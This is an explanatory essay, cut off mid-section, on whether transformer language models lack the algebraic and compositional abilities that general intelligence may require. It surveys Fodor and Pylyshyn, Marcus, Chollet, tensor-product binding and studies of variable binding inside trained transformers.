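# Whether general intelligence requires algebraic or compositional abilities that transformer language models lack

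## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. They power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and almost all of these models use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Researchers disagree about whether transformers can become generally intelligent, which for now means competent across the range of problems that people handle.

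One argument that they cannot is older than the transformer. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a version of it against neural networks in 1988, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued a related case since the late 1990s. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires certain algebraic and compositional abilities, chiefly applying a rule to any value whatever and recombining known parts without limit.
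2. Transformer language models lack these abilities.
3. So such models cannot become generally intelligent unless someone adds something to them.

An essay in Communications of the ACM states both premises, that true generalisation requires symbolic variables and that deep neural networks do not have them. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus writes that symbol manipulation "must be part of the mix". He wants to keep neural networks but join them to explicit symbolic machinery, such as a planner or a program interpreter, in a neurosymbolic system. People can accept the conclusion and still reject his remedy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models lead to real intelligence, but Scientific American reports that he calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

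### The abilities in question

Compositionality means that the parts of a whole and the way they combine determine its meaning or result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) points out that road signs have this property, or something close to it. A red circle with a diagonal bar means much the same thing wherever it appears. It forbids left turns when it is over an arrow bending left, and trucks when it is over a truck.

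Systematicity is a property of the mind that understands a language. A systematic mind that can handle one arrangement of parts can also handle related arrangements, so a person who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" also understands "the dog is awake". But it is unclear that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Philosophers who raise this objection conclude that systematicity presupposes clearly defined categories of words, which natural languages may not have.

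Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts from a finite number of parts. Most listeners have probably never heard the phrase "my neighbour's dentist's brother's dog", but they can understand it, and could still do so with another possessive or two added. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is length generalisation, which means correctly handling problems longer or deeper than any in training. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which a model that has seen "A and B" should be able to handle "A and B and C".

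An algebraic rule is stated over a variable, so it applies to every value the variable can take, including new ones. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* gives the example of school multiplication: multiply the rightmost column, carry the extra to the left, and so on. The procedure works on any digits, so a child who has mastered it can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. Using it also requires variable binding, which means linking a particular value to a particular role (this 7 is the digit to carry). A system can have compositional ability without algebraic ability. For example, it might recombine familiar words correctly but fail on a made-up word, which tests whether the rule covers new values.

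All four definitions leave open whether they describe behaviour or machinery. The entry on compositionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes process compositionality, where a system computes the whole from its parts, from outcome compositionality, where its inputs and outputs only make it look as if it does. For example, a speaker may have memorised "better late than never" whole instead of composing it from its words. If general intelligence requires only the outcome, behavioural tests can settle the second premise. If it requires the process, testing that premise means looking inside the network, and the same entry reports that language models do seem to arrive at partial compositional analyses from training on text alone. If they turned out to handle new sentences well without any such analysis inside, that would count against the first premise, because they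 would be managing without the machinery it says is required.

The word "compositional" also excludes very little until someone says what the parts are. Zadrozny proved in 1994 that one can re-encode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one, provided the meanings of the parts may be abstract enough. A test of a model's compositionality is therefore informative only if the experimenter fixes the parts and the rule for combining them beforehand.

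### What a transformer does

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in stages. It then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it revises the vectors. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's predictions over a very large body of text.

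Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the network computes three more: a query (roughly, what this position needs), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the content it would hand over). To update position *i*, the network compares its query with the key at each position *j* that it may draw on and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

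weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over every available position *m*. In a language model, the available positions are *i* itself and those before it. The result for position *i* is the average of the value vectors under these weights. This works like a dictionary lookup that returns a blend of entries. As an invented example, suppose that in "The kitten sleeps because it is tired", the weights at "it" are 0.85 on "kitten" and 0.15 spread over the other available positions. The vector at "it" then receives mostly information about the kitten. Real models run many such lookups in parallel.

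Each layer consists of a round of attention followed by a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. A model has a fixed number of layers, commonly dozens. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces one output token, which the surrounding software appends to the text before the next pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model uses the same number per token for easy and hard questions.

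Chain of thought loosens that limit. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and because each token it writes joins the input, later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. The top layer's output can return to the bottom layer only through these written tokens. Developers now sell models that do this at length as "reasoning models". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) disputes the label, arguing that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what transformers compute.

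### Three senses of "lack"

The second premise is that transformers lack these abilities, and "lack" can mean at least three things: the architecture cannot express the ability, training does not produce it, or the trained model does not use it reliably. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a person who knows "jump", "turn left" and "twice" and so understands "jump twice". If "twice" is an algebraic rule, the correct output for any command X is X X. Three small hypothetical networks given this task can show how the meanings differ.

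The first network has no attention, so no information about X reaches the position that must produce the output. The network therefore cannot express the rule, whatever its weights.

If the second network had attention, an engineer could set its weights by hand so that it copies X twice. But if it were instead trained on only ten verbs and memorised the ten answers, it would fail on "dax twice", where "dax" is a made-up verb. The network would be able to express the rule but would not have learned it, and a wider range of verbs in training might have been enough for it to learn the rule.

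The third network did learn to copy, but it doesn't copy reliably. It handles "dax twice" in isolation but occasionally repeats the wrong verb in a long paragraph full of other commands.

Each sense calls for its own evidence and its own repair.

| Sense of "lack" | What would establish it | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot express | A proof that no setting of the weights works, for a stated size of network and number of passes | Another architecture, more layers, more passes |
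| Does not learn | Training runs in which the rule fails to appear although suitable weights exist | Other data, objectives or training methods |
| Does not use reliably | Tests of a trained model over many wordings and distractions | More training, checking, repeated attempts |

The argument's conclusion is that transformer language models *cannot become* generally intelligent. This follows if the architecture cannot express an ability that general intelligence requires, or if no practical training method would produce that ability. Unreliability in today's models supports only the weaker conclusion that they are not yet generally intelligent.

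Proponents mean different things by the claim. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, presents the problem as one of reliability. Marcus argues that systems without explicit variables are "out of luck" beyond the space of their training examples, which is a claim about both architecture and learning. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, give the most exact statement of the three, which attributes the problem to training.

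György and colleagues describe ordinary training as a search for weights θ that minimise the expected loss L(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], the average error over examples Z drawn from some distribution. They contrast this with exact learning, Angluin's (1988) criterion, which replaces the average with the worst case: L*(θ) = supₓ E[ℓ((x, Y), θ) | x], where x ranges over every well-formed input and Y is the correct response. A model that always fails on one input in a million, and on no others, has a negligible average loss but the highest possible worst-case loss. György and colleagues prove that even for a target as simple as the coefficients of a linear classifier over bit strings, ordinary learners settle on statistical shortcuts unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or supplies an extremely large number of examples.

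György and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2023) that isolates the learning sense almost completely. Transformers that could represent the solution to some simple reasoning problems scored perfectly on new examples from the training distribution, but fell to chance on examples from a different one. Those networks processed text in both directions, unlike current language models, so the result does not automatically apply to current models. György and colleagues also concede that newer models often succeed where earlier papers reported failures. They see some support for their thesis in the fact that people keep finding new failures of the same kind. This shows that errors remain, but not whether they are becoming rarer.

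These senses are easy to confuse. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) treats a result about trained models as a limit of their architecture. It reports a test on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The best model got 89.4% of individual cells right but only 0.34% of whole grids, which the paper calls definitive evidence of "a fundamental architectural limitation". But a score from trained models cannot show that no weights would do better. The gap between the two percentages is also weak evidence, because a large gap can arise without any missing ability. If each cell of a 50-cell grid were right with probability 0.894, independently of the others, the whole grid would be right about 0.4% of the time, although errors in real grids are not independent.

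### Which system the claim is about

"The model" can also mean a model that answers immediately, one that writes out intermediate steps, or one that uses tools. When multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, a model that answers immediately must produce the leading digit in its first pass, although that digit can depend on carries from far to the right. If it writes intermediate steps, it can set out the partial products and add them up. If it has tools, it can write one line of code and have an ordinary program do the multiplication. The claim that the model cannot multiply long numbers might therefore be true in the first case, partly true in the second and false in the third.

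The Infobae column *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares a tool-using model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness is the program outside that picks up each slip, carries out the request and decides what information goes back in.

Marcus says which of these he means. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he quotes his own earlier denial that language models, with or without the written reasoning, are a direct route to the sort of general intelligence that could transform society. He exempts systems with symbolic parts, and Infobae reports his view that companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming since late 2023 without admitting it. If he is right, the success of current products does not count against his second premise, because they already contain the "something added". But his conclusion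 then sets no limit on what those products can become.

Written steps are harder to classify. Calling them an addition to the model would be odd, because the weights are the same and the model produces the text itself. It would also make the conclusion much less interesting, since the leading developers already sell models that write out steps.

### What counts as general intelligence

The first premise depends on how general intelligence is defined. OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence as a machine that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Critics find this definition too broad. A commentary on the German technology site Golem.de, summarised in etailment's *LLMs sind keine AGI* (2026), objects that an accounting program would partly meet the criteria. The definition covers only how well a system does the work, so the system could rely on rules, a very large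 number of memorised patterns or a calculator. The first premise then becomes an empirical prediction that most valuable work contains enough novelty, or long enough chains of steps, to defeat any system without general rules. The system need not be perfect, since the people it must outperform make mistakes.

A second group of definitions concerns learning. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. Etailment also reports LeCun's definition, the ability to solve new problems. He borrows from the psychologist Jean Piaget the idea that intelligence shows when someone's knowledge runs out and they still have to act. Under these definitions, the first premise looks much stronger. A rule over a variable is about the most efficient thing a learner can take from a handful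 of examples, because it covers every further case without more learning. The second premise is also easier to defend, because a model that needs a billion worked examples to master multiplication has the skill but fails a test of learning efficiency.

Legg and Hutter's 2007 formal definition averages performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A system that mishandled one family of problems would lose only that family's share of the score, so whether general intelligence "requires" an ability becomes a matter of degree. György and colleagues use a much stricter standard, under which general intelligence includes sound deduction that is correct on every well-formed input, and unaided people do not meet it.

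That last result points to a difficulty with any list of requirements. People are the only generally intelligent beings available for study, as Bakshi (2026) acknowledges in *What General Intelligence Requires*, so a feature of human thought may be a requirement of intelligence or just a fact about humans. Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence is the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies across any domain, given sufficient time and information. He keeps a candidate requirement only if a system without it would fail to meet that definition in some non-trivial class of domains. By the same test, defenders of the first premise need to show specifically what a system could not learn to do without general rules or reusable parts.

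## Why general intelligence might need rules and reusable parts

The best-known arguments for the first premise are about people. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that only structured mental representations can explain a certain feature of human thought, and in 2001 Marcus argued that people apply rules to things they have never encountered. Even if both are right, we need a further argument to show that every general intelligence must work this way. Two arguments might show this without assuming anything about human psychology. One is based on the number of possible thoughts, and the other, Chollet's, is based on efficient learning.

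### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue against connectionism, the theory that thinking consists of activity spreading through a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They begin by arguing that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Their evidence comes from language. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who memorises a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, native speakers who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn think animal thought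 is systematic too. They doubt that any animal can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger.

Symbolic systems have this property by default. If the thought that John loves the girl is a structure built from JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL, a mind that can build it has everything it needs to build the thought that the girl loves John. The same goes for inference. A rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" applies to the form of the premise, so it works whatever P and Q are.

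Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind networks in which a unit, or a pattern over many units, stands for a whole thought. Such a network could represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) without being able to represent bRa. It could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or draw such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. They call a mind with arbitrary gaps like these "punctate". Since there are no punctate minds, they conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

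A connectionist could reply by building only networks that have both aRb and bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. They want a mechanism that makes every mind systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries would produce perfect behaviour, and it is probably the most efficient design for a language this small. But if every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the table doesn't explain why none has only three.

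Symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that one could write a grammar in which *a* may only come first, and a mind with that grammar would have aRb but lack bRa. They reply that such a grammar needs an extra clause, so the gap has to be added on purpose. The argument therefore depends on which designs are systematic without special arrangements. This leaves open the possibility that training might make a network systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not consider in any detail. If the training data contains thousands of names in both roles, reusing one treatment of each name may be easier to learn than thousands of separate ones. Experiments have to settle whether training favours reuse.

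In the 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a neural network can implement a symbolic system, much as transistors do, though people who cite the paper against language models usually don't mention this. As Goodale and Mascarenhas put it, the dispute was never about whether a neural network could behave systematically. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, their theory fails, and if the networks explain it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought", the theory offers no alternative to that language. This is a serious problem for someone proposing a rival theory of the human mind, but not for someone building an AI system, who would be happy if training produced a working symbolic system inside the network.

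### Marcus's three components

*Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), divides the idea that minds manipulate symbols into three claims:

- Minds represent relationships between variables, such as "to form the progressive of any verb, add *-ing* to its stem".
- Minds have recursively structured representations, in which one structure can sit inside another. This lets them distinguish the book that is on the table from the table that is on the book.
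- Minds represent individuals separately from kinds, for example Felix from cats in general.

Marcus stresses that any of these three claims could be true while the others are false. The first is about algebraic ability and the second about compositional ability. The third comes up less often in arguments about AI, but a household robot that knew a lot about cats and could not keep track of which one it had already fed would lack an important ability. Marcus says he cannot prove that the mind manipulates symbols, only that the idea fits the facts and that the alternatives proposed so far do not.

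His best-known example concerns the first claim. In *Relations between Variables*, the book's third chapter, Marcus gives four training examples in which the output equals the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. He then asks what the output should be for 1111, and people say 1111. He also trained a small network only on numbers ending in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and it generally answered 1110.

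The standard training method, backpropagation, explains why. It changes the weight of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* by

Δwᵢⱼ = η · δⱼ · xᵢ

where η is a small constant, δⱼ is the error signal at the receiving unit and xᵢ is the activity of the sending unit. The rightmost input was 0 in every training example, so xᵢ was 0 and the connections leaving that unit never changed. Meanwhile the correct value of the rightmost output was always 0, so training pushed that output towards 0 whatever the input. The network's success with the other three digits could not help, because the connections into each output unit learn from that unit's own errors. Units in the middle of the network do receive error signals from all the outputs, but Marcus argues that this shared influence is not enough to carry the rule across.

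Marcus trained a second network to test whether the first had failed only because one of its input units had never been switched on. The second network had an extra input telling it whether to copy a number or invert it (turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1). He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111, even though it had been trained to invert numbers ending in 1.

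Marcus accepts that 1110 is a mathematically legitimate way to extend the training data, in which the final digit was never 1, although people extend it differently. He also accepts that such networks can represent the rule. If an engineer connected each input only to the matching output, the network would copy any number, and its wiring would look much like that of a copying circuit in a computer chip. A network that encodes the whole number as the activity of a single unit has to generalise, because it can learn only one multiplier. With a weight of 1 it copies every number, but it could never learn a phone book, because no multiplier links names to numbers.

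Of the three senses of "lack", Marcus's result concerns learning, and only when the input is presented in one particular way. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) likewise argues that whether a learner extends "these two are the same" to new items depends on the input encoding and the training procedure. Marcus's derivation also assumes separate connections for each digit. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so the derivation does not apply to it unchanged.

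### The infant experiments

Marcus and three colleagues looked for the same ability in infants in 1999. They played two minutes of artificial speech to 16 seven-month-olds. Some infants heard strings of syllables with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Each infant heard 16 strings, three times each. The infants then heard 12 test strings made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Half of the test strings broke the pattern the infant had heard earlier. The researchers timed how long each infant looked towards a light flashing next to the loudspeaker.

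Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when a string broke the pattern. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for these strings and 6.3 seconds for strings that followed the pattern. The infants could not have relied on which syllable tends to follow which, because they had never heard any of the test syllables. A second experiment ruled out a cue from voiced and unvoiced consonants, and again 15 of 16 looked longer when the pattern was broken. A third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so noticing the repetition would not help infants tell them apart. All 16 still looked longer when the pattern was broken. *ManyBabies 3*, a later multi-laboratory study of the same ability, reports a standardised effect size of 1.13 for the first experiment, which is very large for research on infants.

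Later evidence is mixed. *Dog is a dog is a dog* (Saffran, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) found that seven-month-olds could also pick up these patterns from pictures of dogs and cats, so the ability does not seem specific to speech. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments on 1,318 infants and described the literature's findings as messy and occasionally contradictory. The most direct check, *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022), repeated the ABA and ABB experiment in four laboratories with the original recordings and 96 infants, six times as many as in the first experiment. It found no difference in looking time.

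This failure weakens the claim that infants learn algebraic rules from two minutes of speech. It does much less to weaken the claim that people have such rules, because the evidence from adults doesn't depend on measuring how long they look at something. An adult who hears "a rose is a rose, a lily is a lily, a blicket is a" will say "blicket". Marcus found that a well-known next-word prediction network, which had one unit per word, failed to complete the sentence this way.

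### Counting possible thoughts

A language has too many possible sentences for any learner, human or not, to learn each one separately. Suppose an invented language has 200 names and 100 verbs that work like "introduced" in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Each sentence has three roles to fill, so there are 200 × 200 × 200 × 100 = 800 million sentences, including odd ones like "Ann introduced Ann to Ann". Ten more verbs such as "believed", used in sentences like "Dan believed that Ann introduced Bill to Claire", add 200 × 10 × 800 million = 1.6 trillion sentences. A second layer ("Eve said that Dan believed that...") adds 3.2 quadrillion.

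Suppose a training set has 100 trillion tokens and each sentence takes ten. Even if the set consisted entirely of different two-layer sentences from this small language, it would contain only about one in 320 of the possible two-layer sentences. A learner that knows the 310 words and a few rules for combining them can handle all of them.

The finite count is enough to show that no learner can manage by only memorising whole sentences, so the argument does not require infinitely many thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn were wary of relying on infinity, since a connectionist can deny that people have unlimited capacities, and based their argument on systematicity instead.

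The count does not yet show that a learner needs rules, because a network that treats similar sentences similarly will also produce answers for sentences it has never seen, often good ones. This approach fails when sentences that look alike need different answers. "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Bill introduced Ann to Claire" contain the same words, and a system that cannot keep track of who did the introducing will confuse them however much it has read. The count supports a need to reuse knowledge about parts while keeping track of their roles. Symbols are one way to do this, but the count cannot show that they are the only way.

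### Chollet's argument from efficiency

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills comes from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. His formula covers tasks that a system's designers did not prepare it for. Without its weightings, it comes to roughly

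intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the solution to the test cases differs a lot from the simplest solution to the training cases. Priors are the relevant knowledge already in the system.

A system scores well on this measure if it can assemble solutions from pieces it already has. Suppose a learner knows 20 operations on shapes, such as "rotate" or "fill in". It can combine them into 20⁴ = 160,000 four-step procedures. It needs only about 17 bits of information (the answers to about 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions) to identify one of them, and a few worked examples can easily supply that. A learner that could not reuse its operations would have to learn each procedure from scratch.

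A learner that has the pieces still needs good guesses about which of the 160,000 combinations to try, and neural networks are well suited to making such guesses. So even on Chollet's account, rules are only part of what a system needs, and he has long favoured combining them with neural networks.

The argument also depends on accepting his definition. Under OpenAI's definition, a company could make up for inefficient learning with more data, as long as the work did not change faster than the company could collect new data.

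### Binding roles without symbols

An early reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn was that they had described networks too narrowly. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed to many connectionist attempts to build structured representations, and concluded that the two sides could not be disagreeing about whether representations have structure. Paul Smolensky developed the most influential scheme of this kind, the tensor product, in which a list of numbers can record who did what to whom.

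The scheme represents each filler (such as John) and each role (such as lover) as a vector. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, and it represents a whole sentence by adding the bindings together. For example, suppose John = (1, 2), the girl = (3, 1), lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). Each binding is then a 2×2 grid.

| What the grid represents | Top row | Bottom row |
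|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| "John loves the girl" (sum of the two above) | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| "The girl loves John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences combine the same vectors but have different grids. We can find the lover in "John loves the girl" by multiplying each row, entry by entry, by the lover vector, adding the results and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), the vector for John. The loved vector gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is the girl. The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. The network can therefore recover John even though no single number in the grid stands for him. It could recover a new name with the vector (5, −1) just as exactly, with no further training.

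Tensor products can also use few units. In Marcus's example of 128 fillers and 4 roles, giving each pairing its own unit would take 512 units, while a tensor product with the most compact codes takes 23. Those codes are too short for a sentence that uses all four roles at once, because at most two role vectors of length two can be linearly independent. With role vectors of length four, the total is 39 units (7 for the filler, 4 for the role and 28 for their product), still far fewer than 512.

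Marcus notes that a tensor product in Smolensky's scheme represents a binding but does not apply any operation to it, so a network would need further machinery to use a rule. In the basic scheme, putting a sentence inside a sentence also requires a bigger grid, and each further level multiplies the size again. Smolensky designed the scheme by hand, and Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that he agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that systematicity, which symbolic systems get almost automatically, takes considerable ingenuity to obtain in a network. His grids therefore refute the claim that networks cannot bind values to roles, but they leave open whether training would ever lead a network to do it. Researchers have since found forms of binding inside trained language models.

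### How systematic people are

If general intelligence required perfectly systematic reasoning, people would not have it. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Some conclusions were believable and others were not, but a rule that operated only on the form of an argument would ignore this difference. Participants accepted about 89% of valid conclusions when they were believable but only 56% when they were not. They accepted 71% of invalid conclusions when they were believable and 10% when they were not.

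Psychologists have found similar effects with conditional rules. Most people fail when they must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, but many more succeed when a rule of the same form concerns who is old enough to drink beer. People's physical skills can be narrower still. Marcus himself describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the feedback participants received when pointing at targets with a computer mouse. Participants adjusted their aim mainly near the places where they had received feedback, and less and less farther away.

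Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard answer to such evidence is that competence can be unlimited even when performance is limited. Nearly everyone fails to understand sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is easy, even though it also has clauses inside clauses. They also note that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper, which suggests that people know the rule but run short of memory or attention.

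This answer works well for difficult sentences but less well for the logic problems, because the believable and unbelievable arguments had comparable forms and should have put similar demands on memory. People did respond to logical form, though. They accepted more valid than invalid conclusions, by 18 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 46 when it was not. This suggests that people have something like general rules but use them unreliably. Unreliable use is the third sense of "lack", and it did not stop people from developing logic and then using it to check one another's reasoning.

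### Whether approximate compositionality is enough

Smolensky also questioned whether the parts of a thought stay the same from one context to another. In his example, comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" gives a different representation of coffee than comparing "man with coffee" and "man without coffee". He argued that these meanings share only a family resemblance and that composition is approximate.

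Fodor and Pylyshyn reply with an example of an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings are merely similar, someone has to explain what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion, and Fodor and Pylyshyn complain that nobody has.

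But their own principle of compositionality requires only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression in which it occurs. They also allow for idioms such as "kick the bucket". So both sides accept some variation but disagree about how much reasoning can tolerate. That depends on how long the reasoning is. If each step preserves meaning well enough 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a three-step inference succeeds 97% of the time and a hundred-step inference 37% of the time. Approximate composition may therefore be adequate for conversation but not for a long proof, unless something catches the errors. People have the same problem and deal with it by writing down their steps and checking them.

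### Behaviour and representation

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning researchers have mostly used benchmarks that measure whether a model's answers are systematic, while Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about whether its internal representations are. Goodale and Mascarenhas make the same criticism of the networks that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

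Even systematic behaviour is hard to test for. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic system handles new combinations of familiar words, provided that each word has already appeared in that grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic system can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training, which Hadley considered closest to what people do. Testing for strong systematicity therefore requires knowing which positions each word occupied in the training data. Researchers can easily check this for an artificial language, but it is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet.

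A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Vegner and colleagues describe a task that psychologists used to test whether animals understand "same" and "different". Some animals were responding to the amount of variety in a set of items, without comparing the items. A test can also miss an ability that is there, as when a young child knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to reach for it. Vegner and colleagues therefore recommend looking inside the network as well as testing it.

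The counting argument gives a practical reason to care about a system's inner workings, even if all that matters for general intelligence is what the system can do. A test of a million sentences would sample about one in three billion of the two-layer sentences in the small invented language above. A perfect score would be good evidence that the system can handle other sentences drawn in the same way, but only weak evidence that it can handle unusual ones. If researchers found a mechanism inside the network that binds any name to any role, they would have a reason to expect success on sentences that nobody has tested. They would also be closer to the kind of explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

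### The version of the premise that survives

The strong version of the first premise, that general intelligence requires explicit symbols or a human-like cognitive architecture, is not well supported. The systematicity argument is an inference from facts about human minds to the structure of human minds, and a different kind of intelligence might achieve the same results in another way. Marcus admits he cannot rule out alternatives that nobody has yet proposed. Tensor products show that roles and fillers do not need separate symbols. The studies of human reasoning show that a generally intelligent being can often break the rules of logic.

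A weaker version of the claim is much easier to defend. Any system that learns from limited experience and handles an enormous range of situations must reuse what it knows about parts in new arrangements, keep track of which part has which role, and apply at least some operations to values it has never seen. It must do this reliably enough that checking can catch the remaining errors. How much of this ability it needs depends on how unfamiliar its tasks are and how many steps they take.

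This version does not specify what form the mechanism must take, which makes the second premise harder to defend. To establish that premise, critics have to show that transformers cannot do what variables do, do not learn to, or do it too unreliably. Pointing out that a network contains no explicit variables is not enough.

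## How a transformer binds values to variables

A variable in a computer program is a name with a value attached, and the program uses the name to look up the value. Transformers have no built-in variables, but attention works as a kind of lookup, so training might produce something that does the same job. Researchers have tested this by training small transformers on tasks that need variables and by tracing how larger models solve similar tasks.

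### Lookup by matching

The simplest example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified. An attention head is one of the parallel lookups in a layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose the text so far is "dax 7 wug 4 dax", and each item is one token. The induction head predicts "7", with help from a head in an earlier layer:

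1. In the earlier layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of what it finds. The vector at "7" now records that "dax" came before it, and the vector at "4" records "wug".
2. In the later layer, the final "dax" produces a query that matches any key meaning "dax came before me". The best match is at "7".
3. The head copies the value at that position, so "7" becomes the likeliest next token.

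The same weights can complete "blue 2 red 9 blue" with "2", because the procedure depends on whether two tokens match and not on which tokens they are.

However, attention returns a weighted blend, while a computer's memory returns exactly one entry. Suppose the matching position scores 5 and every other position scores 0. With four other positions, the match receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97% of the weight. With 400 others, it receives 27%. Training can compensate by increasing the matching score, but names with similar vectors will still take weight from one another.

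*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compares attention to vector symbolic architectures, which bind roles to fillers as Smolensky's tensor products do, but without producing a longer vector. For example, multiplying the role (1, −1, 1, −1) by the filler (1, 1, −1, −1) entry by entry binds them into (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that result by the role again recovers the filler. In Dhayalkar's reading, keys act as roles, values act as fillers, and a query retrieves the filler whose role it matches. Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, so one vector can hold several bindings.

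The comparison works best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention concentrates on a few positions. Otherwise the bindings interfere, and Dhayalkar thinks this is why models sometimes confuse variables. His argument is conceptual, so we need experiments to find out what trained models do.

### Following assignments in a program

Feng and Steinhardt found an early example of binding inside language models in 2023. In "Ann lives in Paris and Bill lives in Rome", a model can attach one internal label to both "Ann" and "Paris" and another to both "Bill" and "Rome". It then answers a question about Ann's city by finding the city that shares her label. They called these labels binding IDs and found them in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

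Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs to see how training produces variable binding (*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, 2025). Each program had 16 assignments and ended with a query for the value of one variable. For example, a program might contain k = 2, j = k and w = j, and end with a query for w. The network had to follow a chain of up to four hops and ignore assignments outside that chain.

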